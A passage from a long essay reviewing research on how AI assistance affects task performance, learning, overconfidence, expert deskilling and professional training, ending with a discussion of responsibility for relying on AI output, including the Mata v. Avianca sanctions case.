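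The coding scores are less impressive than they look, because they measure how many of ten steps a consultant got right. Only five of the 167 consultants with ChatGPT found the right five customers, and none of the 133 without it did. A nearly correct script would have been of little use to a manager who needed that list. The prediction scores may be too harsh, because they measure how close a consultant's answer was to the most similar answer from a data scientist. A consultant who used a sound method that none of the data scientists had used would score badly.

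Afterwards, the consultants answered five questions about coding, statistics and prediction without ChatGPT. Those who had used it for the tasks did no better overall than those who had not. For example, about 35% of each group could say how to select rows of a table in Python. Wiles and colleagues therefore compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a frame that makes people stronger only while they wear it.

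The comparison is probably right, but five short questions are weak evidence for it. About 91% of the consultants without ChatGPT already knew the probability of getting three heads in a row, so that question left little room for improvement. The consultants also never repeated a task without ChatGPT, which would have tested more directly whether they could now do it. *Generative AI & Changing Work* (2025), a review of studies of people at work, similarly found that many people used AI to complete tasks they hadn't known how to do, but did not become more skilled.

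### How far from home

The consultants' own work was fairly close to data science. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested whether AI helps less as people move further from their own field. They ran an experiment at IG, a British financial company, with three groups of employees:

- writers who regularly produced articles for the company's website;
- marketing specialists, who did related work but didn't write articles; and
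- technology specialists, meaning programmers and data scientists.

Everyone first planned an article and then wrote it, some with the help of AI tools built for the company. IG executives rated the results from 1 to 5. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives these average scores for the 78 participants:

| Group | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
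|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

With AI, all three groups planned articles about equally well, and better than the writers had without it. The marketing specialists using AI also wrote articles about as well as the writers. But AI did not improve the technology specialists' articles, which scored 3.42 without it. Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point where AI can no longer close the gap a "GenAI wall".

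Interviews with the participants suggest why. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) describes how technology specialists edited the AI's drafts as if they were technical documents. They made articles too short to do well in search engines and cut lines that encouraged readers to act, because these seemed unnecessary. One data scientist admitted, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" The marketing specialists could improve a draft because they already knew what a good article looked like.

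Many of the technology specialists pasted in what the AI had written, according to Harvard Business Review. Bojinov, who worked on the experiment, told the workplace publication Charter that people in a field they don't understand are "just performing at the baseline of the model". If so, the AI's drafts were not very good to begin with. The other possibility is that the drafts were good and editing made them worse. A score for an unedited draft would help to decide between these explanations, but Harvard Business Review doesn't give one.

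The experiment was also small. Each of the three groups was split into people with and without AI, which left only about 13 people in each of the six conditions. The executives judged the articles by what their company wanted, and some customers might prefer an article without the marketing.

The BCG trial offers some support from a larger sample. This table shows how many percentage points ChatGPT added to the scores of consultants who had never coded and of those who were already competent coders:

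| Task | Never coded | Competent coders |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 55 | 51 |
| Statistics | 31 | 16 |
| Prediction | 9 | 27 |

On the coding and statistics tasks, beginners gained at least as much as competent coders. On the prediction task they gained less, perhaps nothing, though the difference between the groups is small enough to be due to chance. This task was the most open-ended, since the consultants had to decide what makes a match predictable and choose a method for measuring it. In both experiments, AI seems to have helped outsiders most when the task had a clear structure, while their prior knowledge seems to have mattered more when they had to judge for themselves what a good result would be.

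Users can't always tell in advance whether AI will help with a task. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an earlier experiment with 758 BCG consultants, found that AI improved people's work on some tasks and made it worse on others that seemed about equally difficult.

### Whether people notice what they lack

People who know they don't understand something can ask for help. Internet searches may have made gaps in understanding harder to notice even before language models were in common use. In 2015, the psychologists Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil had some people look up explanations of everyday things online, such as how a zip works, while others did not use the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated subjects. The people who had searched gave themselves higher ratings, although the searches had taught them nothing about those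 subjects. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for knowledge of their own. The study compared only self-ratings, so it doesn't show how well anyone could actually explain anything.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, compared people's estimates with their real scores. They gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult GPT-4o at least once on each problem. The averages were:

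| Score out of 20 | Participants' estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with GPT-4o | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Participants without GPT-4o | 11.6 | 9.5 |

The last figure comes from 3,543 other people who did the same problems without AI in an earlier study. Because the comparison wasn't randomised, the figure is only a rough guide to how these participants would have done without AI.

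The participants overestimated their own scores by 3.5 points and GPT-4o's by about 4, so much of their overconfidence may have been misplaced confidence in the model. If they had known that it would get only 13 or 14 problems right, they might have estimated their own scores at close to that too. Fisher and colleagues described a different mistake, in which people credited themselves with knowledge they had only looked up.

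Even the 22 top scorers using AI overestimated themselves, thinking they had solved 17.7 problems when they had solved 16, whereas the best performers on these problems tend to underestimate themselves slightly when working without AI. Participants who knew more about the technical side of AI were more confident but less accurate in their estimates.

The published version of the study added a second experiment. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, participants could earn extra money by judging their performance accurately. Most rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per problem, and many simply copied the problem in. Someone who works this way has few chances to notice contradictions in the model's answers or to find flaws in its reasoning by asking a follow-up question.

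Using a model doesn't seem to teach people its limits either, at least not in a few hours. After the tasks at BCG, Wiles and colleagues asked the consultants how likely GPT-4 was to solve various problems. It couldn't solve four of them, including choosing the best move in noughts and crosses. Consultants who had not used ChatGPT for the tasks put its chances on these four at 65% to 75%. Those who had used it gave estimates 5 to 10 percentage points higher. They were also about 6 points more confident that it could help with crossword clues, which it could. So using ChatGPT seems to have raised their opinion of it in general without helping them tell what it could do from what it couldn't.

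*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports a similar pattern across many studies, especially among novices. One explanation it gives is that people usually start checking their work when the task feels difficult, and a quick, fluent answer removes that feeling.

Not every study finds overconfidence. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average, those who had worked with AI and no other support underestimated their scores by about half a question, and those who had worked without AI by nearly one. The difference between the conditions was not statistically significant. People could also tell their right answers from their wrong ones fairly well. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the chance that they were more confident in the right one was about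 70% in the AI-only group and 75% in the group without AI, compared with 50% for guessing. People may be better at predicting how they will do on a test than at judging work they have just done with a model, which is what participants did in the study by Fernandes and colleagues.

### What the trials say about the five uses

The trials mostly measured whether people could *apply* a result, and the findings are mixed. The consultants did nearly as well as data scientists on two tasks, and programmers planned articles as well as professional writers. Step 3 is therefore false if "properly" just means applying a result. But AI did not improve the programmers' articles or the decisions of people given medical scenarios, and few of the novices in the laboratory trial completed the central tasks with a model's help. When people failed to apply a good answer, the cause was often what they had told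 the model or what they did to its answer.

Better models should help with some of these problems. Every model named in these trials dates from 2023 or 2024. If GPT-4o had solved all 20 logic problems, anyone who copied its answers and guessed that they had got 16.5 right would have underestimated their score. A better model can also write an article that needs no editing. But if a patient leaves out a symptom, even a better model can't take it into account unless it prompts the patient for more information.

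*Noticing when a result fails* depends partly on whether anyone has told people to look. Part of the statistics task at BCG was to find the errors in a plan of the kind ChatGPT might produce. On this part, consultants without ChatGPT scored 42 points below the data scientists, and those with it scored about 3 points below. So a model can help people find mistakes they could not have found alone. In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, by contrast, people got seven problems wrong on average but thought they had got three or four wrong. Their situation was closer to that of the baker whose assistant enters the orders in dozens, since nobody warns her that this week's total is wrong.

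No trial properly tested whether people could *adapt* a result. The closest test was editing the AI's drafts at IG, where marketing specialists did much better than technology specialists. Researchers could test this directly by giving people a correct answer, changing the problem and observing what they did next. For example, they could give librarians the figure of 385 replies, then tell them that the branch has only 500 members.

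None of the trials made participants defend a result against a challenge. Bean and colleagues asked participants why they had chosen a course of action, but scored their explanations only for the medical conditions they named. One participant's reason was that "the AI seemed pretty confident", which someone could also say of a wrong answer.

The trials were too short to show whether people could *build on* what they got. Wiles and colleagues note that they didn't test a whole data-science project from start to finish. In health, the evidence is often even more limited. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review from September 2026, found that experiments on whether people follow a chatbot's advice had mostly measured what they intended to do. To learn whether people can build on a result, researchers would have to come back months later,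 when, for instance, a consultant's script has become part of a monthly report and somebody wants to change it.

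## How AI assistance affects skill and expertise

What the consultant learned while making her script will matter if somebody asks her to change it months later. Using ChatGPT made no overall difference to how consultants at BCG answered a few questions afterwards, but most of them did not need to become data scientists. Programmers, pupils and doctors do need the skills themselves, and several experiments have tested what happens to those skills when AI does part of the work.

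### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who programmed regularly in Python, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. Each had to write two short programs using Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. All had instructions and could search the web, and a random half also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the complete solution. After at most 35 minutes, everyone took a quiz without AI. It tested whether they understood Trio's main ideas and could read code that used it and find errors in it.

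The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin call this a difference of 17%, though 4.15 is about 15% of 27. A summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. People with AI took about 23 minutes and people without it about 25, a difference that may well be due to chance. Some saved no time because they spent up to 11 minutes dealing with the assistant. But AI did help people finish, as all 26 people who had it completed the second program, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

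The gap between people with and without AI was widest on the questions about finding errors. The typical person without AI had run into three errors while programming, and the typical person with AI only one. Shen and Tamkin think people learned from having to fix their own mistakes. If so, the assistant helped programmers get working code but left them less able to notice when code fails.

Not everyone with the assistant learned less. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of the people with AI into six groups:

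| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
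| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the people without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been better learners to begin with, so asking for explanations might not prevent the loss for others. The highest average also comes from just two people.

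A larger experiment gives a reason to take this problem seriously. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave adults a series of fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, with the solution to each problem already loaded. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. In their second experiment, with 585 people, the AI group solved 71% of these final problems and the control group solved 77%. The first experiment found a much wider gap, 57% to 74%, but it excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and AI helped weak participants avoid exclusion.

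Most people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The 37 who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89%. Since neither they nor the people without AI had any help from it, those who chose to ignore it probably did better because they were more skilled at the task or keener on it, even though all the groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start.

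Fifteen minutes is too short a time for people to forget fractions, so forgetting can't explain the result. People who got answers from the AI had practised less. They also skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 7% for people without AI. Liu and colleagues suspect that the AI users had come to expect immediate answers.

People who use AI may also remember little of the work they hand in. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of participants who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had used it. Two days later, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line at all. This is unsurprising if they hadn't written the code, but it would make the code harder for them to defend.

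### A chatbot that gives answers and one that gives hints

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared two ways of using AI without letting students choose between them. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some classes practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a tutoring version of the same model, which was instructed to give hints instead of answers, with instructions that drew on teachers' advice. The rest had no AI. All the students then took an exam without any help.

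An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the results. Students with the plain chatbot did 48% better than the others on the practice problems, but 17% worse in the exam. Students with the tutoring version did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam as students who had never had AI. (The 17% is a share of the other students' score. Measured that way, Shen and Tamkin's programmers did about 25% worse.)

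Since both chatbots used the same model, the harm must have come from how the plain one responded and how students used it. Bastani and colleagues think that students treated it as a "crutch". The tutoring version avoided the harm, but its large advantage in practice did not carry over to the exam, so a student's success while using a tutor is poor evidence that they are learning. Students may not realise this, as Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

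### Colonoscopies with and without AI

Programmers and pupils may fail to gain a skill, but whether experts lose one they already have is a separate question. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps. Some of these are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. An AI system (not a language model) can draw a box around anything in the video that looks like a polyp.

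The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The difference was statistically significant and remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

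However, the doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI. The review notes that the season, a longer-term trend or a change in the patients might explain the fall. For example, if the doctors tended to use AI for the patients who seemed most likely to have adenomas, they would have found fewer in the remaining patients even if their skill had not declined.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

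| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last, so there was no clear sign that the doctors had learned from the AI or lost skill.

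The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian figures are consistent with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall, but it could have been as small as 11%. The studies also tested different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. Similarly, a driver used to parking sensors might hit a post in a borrowed car without them and take more care the next day, but it would be misleading to say that the driver had lost the ability to park.

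### Grandmasters learn from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a chess program that learned only by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to teach people some of its ability.

AlphaZero's neural network represents each chess position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for concepts that might explain its choices by comparing the moves it planned with moves it had considered and rejected. They represented a concept as another list of numbers, v, such that

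v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is the network's list for a position on the line of play AlphaZero chose, and z⁻ is its list for the matching position on a rejected line. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, so the condition requires more of the concept to be present on the chosen line than on the rejected one. Many lists satisfy this, so the researchers picked ones with few nonzero entries. They discarded concepts that already seemed to be present in human games, and concepts whose examples did not help another AI system learn to choose AlphaZero's moves in similar positions.

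Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated three or four of the remaining concepts. Next they studied the same positions together with AlphaZero's analysis. Finally they tried new positions based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues gave the scores in a 2023 preprint, counting an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
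|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each percentage comes from only 12 positions, or 16 for the fourth player. Together, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 positions before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. There was no comparison group, and the later positions may have been easier, so the study is closer to a demonstration than a measurement of how much the lesson helped. One grandmaster solved a position before the lesson, then missed one based on the same concept afterwards. Others mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but decided against it.

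Still, the grandmasters' written comments suggest that they learned something. In one position, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, so that the opponent would chase it back with a pawn, and the pawn's advance left the opponent's king weaker. The grandmaster called this "clever". The same player solved none of the first four positions on that concept, but two of the last four.

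Ryle's chess player received every maxim and still played badly. The grandmasters learned from examples, because the researchers could not put AlphaZero's concepts into words without oversimplifying them. The grandmasters could learn this way because they already knew a great deal about chess. So people can learn know-how that nobody has put into words from a machine, at least if they are nearly able to find it for themselves.

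### Tutors built on language models

Ordinary learners can benefit too. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised mathematics with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Those with ChatGPT's help gained 17% over the lesson, while those with no help gained 1.85%. Those with ChatGPT's help also gained more than those with the human tutors' help, but the difference could be due to chance.

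Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan (2025), in *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, report that high-school students learning English learned more when GPT-4 held interactive homework sessions with them. *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations* (gentic.news) covers another randomised trial, of a tutor that adapted its problems to each student. A gain of 0.15 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of a class of 100 up about six places.

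These results may seem to contradict Bastani's partly because the studies used different comparisons. AI assistance can outperform no help more easily than it can outperform ordinary lessons, and even Bastani's tutoring version might have looked impressive compared with students who had nobody to ask.

Whether the AI gives away the answer also matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the mathematics study, ChatGPT gave worked solutions, and the grandmasters saw AlphaZero's best moves in full. But the grandmasters had tried each position first, so they could compare AlphaZero's choice with their own. A student who types "answer?" can finish a fraction problem without adding any fractions, which is what the test will require. *No, AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) quotes an interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao compared AI tools to "taking a helicopter to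 drop you off at the site", which gets people there without the exercise that would make them fitter.

In Katherine Hawley's terms, people seem to gain a skill when they approach the AI as apprentices but not when they approach it as clients. The same model can serve either kind of user. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* also fits this pattern, since an AI mentor that was not allowed to supply answers helped disadvantaged students manage their own learning. But none of these studies randomly assigned people to try a problem before asking about it, which would be the most direct test.

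Better models may not change the pattern. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many studies, found no significant difference between versions of ChatGPT. Shen and Tamkin expect agents, which can do a whole job from one request, to leave people with even less to practise.

Being a client is often fine. The baker can reasonably decide never to learn programming. But people whose job is to check the AI's work may lack the skill to do so if they have been its clients themselves.

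### Talking about a subject and contributing to it

In 2002, Harry Collins, who studied the laser builders, and his colleague Robert Evans drew a distinction that is useful for considering how much skill checking takes. People with *contributory expertise* can do the work of a field, such as designing an experiment or writing a proof. People with *interactional expertise* can't do the work but can talk about it as fluently as those who do. They usually learn this by talking with specialists for years, as a good science journalist or the manager of a large research project might.

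Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists without ever doing their physics. In 2006 he and a physicist in the field answered the same set of technical questions, and nine other specialists tried to tell which answers were the physicist's. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two picked Collins's.

Interactional expertise is enough for some ways of checking AI work. Someone who has it can tell whether an answer addresses the question specialists care about, and which objection to raise. For instance, confirming that a formal statement means what mathematicians intended requires a thorough command of the field's language, but doesn't obviously require the ability to prove the theorem. Similarly, marketing specialists at IG who didn't write articles could still improve the AI's drafts.

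Interactional expertise, the ability to talk about a field without being able to do its work, is a risky basis for checking when only the checker's judgement can settle whether the work is right. Collins's judges knew the field well and still could not tell a fluent outsider from a colleague. Language models are extremely good at sounding like specialists, so someone who can judge only how an answer sounds is judging the model on what it does best. The programmers who worked without AI became better at finding errors by writing code and watching it fail, which gave them practice in doing the work. A checker who can't do the work therefore needs something else to rely on, such as a proof assistant's kernel, a trial run or a colleague who can do it.

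AI may also make interactional expertise harder to acquire. Developers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that when they program with AI, they talk problems through with colleagues less, read less documentation, and more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do. They reported no real change in how often they fix bugs or solve hard problems on their own. The studies of overconfidence give some reason to doubt these self-reports.

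### Are experts becoming more valuable?

In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, the economist Filipe Campante (2026) argues that AI will increase the demand for people who can interpret its results. He bases this on an experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. He and three colleagues asked some readers to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, while a comparison group saw only real photographs and had to say where they came from. The readers who had struggled with the AI images trusted the news less afterwards, including the *Süddeutsche*'s, but they visited the newspaper's website more and were more likely to keep their subscriptions.

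Help in telling true from false can become more valuable even as it becomes less reliable. Suppose that readers can tell true reports from false ones 90% of the time on their own and 95% with a newspaper's help. Once convincing fakes are common, they might manage only 50% on their own and 80% with help. Readers who use the newspaper are now wrong more often, but its help adds 30 percentage points instead of five. Campante applies the same reasoning to mathematics. Very few people can judge a long machine proof, and even Tao has found OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations hard to understand, so anyone who can help others understand it becomes more valuable. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, reaches a similar conclusion from philosophy.

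The argument holds only if no better help is available. The experiment showed that worried readers turn to a source they trust, but that source doesn't have to be a person. In mathematics, a proof checker can often determine whether a proof is valid more reliably than an expert can. Experts would then be valuable mainly for explaining the proof, which matters only to people who want an explanation. Campante anticipates part of this objection and replies that if people stop asking for explanations and care only whether something works, they will need experts to test it. New drugs do need expert testing, but the baker can test her script herself.

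Greater demand for expertise also doesn't mean that more people will earn a living from it, because one newspaper can serve a million readers and one clear account of a proof can serve every mathematician. Campante may therefore be right about Tao but wrong about the average mathematician.

### How anyone can tell who is an expert

In *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, Goedecke (2026) argues that AI is making it harder for people who want an expert's help to find one. Goedecke, a software engineer, starts from the Fields medallists' complaint about AI and separates two kinds of mathematical work, solving well-known problems and coming up with new ideas. He thinks the second is the real intellectual work, but outsiders can't assess it. To show why, he invents the "Goedecke set", which contains every natural number whose digits add up to a prime. The number 12 belongs to it, because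 1 + 2 = 3, and 13 doesn't. Anyone can make up a concept like this, but it may take specialists decades to find out which ones are worth having.

Famous problems gave outsiders achievements they could recognise. Someone who doesn't know what a Galois representation is can still be impressed that Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Prizes for solving such problems also rewarded the ideas behind the solutions, but they won't do that if AI can solve the problems without producing ideas that people can use.

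Goedecke doubts that premise, because people have repeatedly declared something impossible for language models a few months before a model did it. He is also fairly hopeful about mathematicians, because knowing that a theorem is true should make it easier to find a proof that people can follow. Chess players still compete against one another for prestige, although a program on a phone can beat all of them. The best players have also improved by studying how programs play.

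Tournaments work because organisers can keep computers out, which is much harder in most other work. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25%. They solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform and recording people's screens. An employer who gives applicants a task to do at home has the same problem but no screen recordings to check.

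Employers can instead watch people work, or change the problem halfway through and see what they do. A candidate who has only obtained a result will struggle to adapt or defend it on the spot. But the interviewer must already know the subject, and the process takes far longer than reading a CV. In Goldman's terms, AI weakens the evidence of expertise that novices could use, but not the evidence that only other experts can judge.

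This complicates Campante's argument. The *Süddeutsche* had earned its readers' trust long before AI could generate photographs. Established experts also built their reputations before AI, but an equally able 23-year-old has to build one now, when good work is no longer strong evidence of ability.

### Who trains the beginners

Beginners may also find it harder to get started. In many professions they learn by doing simple tasks for experienced people, who get useful work in return. If AI does those tasks more cheaply, an employer has less reason to take on a beginner. A company can hope to hire experts trained elsewhere, but not every company can do this.

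If companies cut their intake of trainees, the damage would take years to show. Suppose a profession has 3,000 experts, who work for 30 years after their training. It has to train 100 new ones every year to replace those who retire. If it trains only 50 a year for ten years, it will end up 500 short, or about 17%. If training takes five years, the number of experts won't begin to fall until five years after the cut, and by then the problem can't be corrected quickly.

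There is some evidence that companies have cut back on young workers in occupations exposed to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records. They found that since late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after accounting for how individual companies were doing. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline.

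Critics point out that interest rates had risen sharply at about the same time, and that technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. In October 2025, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear sign that AI had disrupted the American labour market as a whole. This is compatible with the payroll study, because young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. But both studies predate the much stronger AI agents of December 2026, so neither is a good guide to what employers are doing now.

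The evidence is mixed on whether AI favours experienced workers. Several studies have found that less experienced programmers gain the most from it, which should make them more attractive to hire. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports a contrary result from Italy, which temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023. Among 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, the less experienced worked faster and wrote better code during the block, while experienced programmers became slightly slower at routine tasks.

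Even beginners who find jobs may practise differently. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a change in how newer cohorts practise an elite skill, but could not establish that AI caused it.

A profession could protect its training by having beginners do some work without AI, but someone would be worse off as a result. If AI caused all the improvement that the inexperienced Norwegian doctors showed while using it, about one patient in 13 would have a polyp missed because a trainee was practising without it. A hospital might avoid most of these misses by having trainees point out what they see before the AI's box appears on the screen. The grandmasters learned in much the same way, by choosing a move before they saw AlphaZero's.

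## Who answers for work its author does not understand

If a trainee misses a polyp, the patient may want compensation and an explanation of what went wrong. The hospital can pay even if nobody there knows why the trainee missed it, but it can't explain the mistake unless someone does. Step 4 of the claim was that nobody can hand over responsibility along with a result, and "responsibility" could mean the duty to compensate or the duty to explain.

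Liability means bearing the penalty or cost when something goes wrong, and it requires no understanding. In many countries, a manufacturer whose faulty kettle gives a customer an electric shock has to pay even if it took all reasonable care. Answerability means being able to give reasons for what one asserts or does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* discusses such differences as "faces" of responsibility.

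People can't give reasons they don't have, so how much they need to understand depends on what they have to answer for. The librarian can't explain why 385 replies are enough, but she may still be able to explain why she trusted the figure, for example because the city's statistics office had tested the model on questions like hers. Stuart treats responsibility for one's skills as a condition of understanding, but the librarian can be responsible for relying on a result she doesn't understand.

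### A cook and a peanut allergy

Philosophers generally hold that people deserve blame for causing harm only if they knew enough about what they were doing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, John presses a button that starts a treadmill with Mary on it, and she falls. On the simplest version of this view, John is to blame only if he was aware that pressing the button would do this and that it was wrong. In *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, Alvarez and Littlejohn excuse someone who sweetens a cup of tea without knowing that the sugar contains arsenic.

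The condition doesn't mention understanding. John can be at fault without knowing how a treadmill works, and ignorance of toxicology doesn't excuse a poisoner. Not understanding something is therefore no excuse on its own, but not knowing it would do harm is an excuse unless the person is to blame for not knowing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that in such cases philosophers "trace" responsibility back to an earlier time. For example, a driver who falls asleep doesn't know what the car is doing, but we blame him for setting off exhausted.

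Suppose a school cook asks a language model which desserts are safe for a child with a peanut allergy. The model wrongly includes a cake, she serves it, and the child falls ill.

If the topping came from a packet that lists peanuts on the label, she could have checked and didn't, and she is clearly at fault. But people can't check everything. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a rule of thumb in 1947, which is that failing to take a precaution is negligent if

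B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If checking her flour total takes the baker $5 worth of time and removes a 1% risk of wasting $100 of flour, she can reasonably skip the check. She can't reasonably skip reading a label for allergens, because that takes seconds and a mistake could kill an allergic child.

Now suppose the topping came from an unlabelled jar. The cook was at fault for relying on the model at all, because she knew she couldn't check what was in the jar and she could have served fruit. She would have an excuse if the child were already struggling to breathe, she couldn't reach the emergency services, and she followed the model's mistaken advice about how to position him. She couldn't check that advice either, but she had nothing better. People who can't check a result have an excuse if they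 had no safer option, or if they had good enough evidence that the source was reliable, given what was at stake. For example, a patient who takes the tablets a doctor prescribed is not at fault, even though this is a clear case of epistemic dependence.

The case is hardest when the label lists lupin flour. Lupin is related to the peanut, and some people with a peanut allergy react to it. The cook reads the label, has never heard of the connection, and serves the cake. She could have looked lupin up, but as far as she could tell, she had already checked everything she needed to.

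*Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) describes two rival views of such cases. Volitionists blame people for their ignorance only if they were aware that they ought to inform themselves better, so volitionists would excuse the cook. Attributionists would ask whether her ignorance came from not caring enough about the child. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, argues that volitionists have too narrow an idea of what people control. Rudy instead asks whether the cook had the capacity to realise that lupin was a risk and a fair chance to use that capacity. She could be to blame if she had attended a course last month that covered lupin, even though the risk never crossed her mind, but probably not if nobody had ever told her about it.

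Rudy's view seems to suit people who use language models best. A fluent answer tends to stop users from feeling that they need to check anything, so volitionists would have to excuse them most often when the models are most persuasive. It can still be hard to say what somebody had a fair chance to realise, but institutions can settle part of this in advance. If a school requires its cooks to compare every label with a list of allergens that includes lupin, the cooks can't later say they didn't know they should check for it.

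### Invented court cases

Courts have dealt with many people who relied on a language model without checking its output. The leading case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline. One of Mata's lawyers did the research with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions, and another signed the filing without reading any of them. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, Mata's lawyers stood by them. In June 2023 the court imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the court found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because of "conscious avoidance".

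In American federal courts, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry, so they have to check it. Anyone with access to a legal database can confirm that a case exists, but usually only a lawyer can tell whether it supports the argument. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a state court rule that now explicitly requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. It also cites a 2025 finding that some AI legal research tools give false information 17% to 33% of the time.

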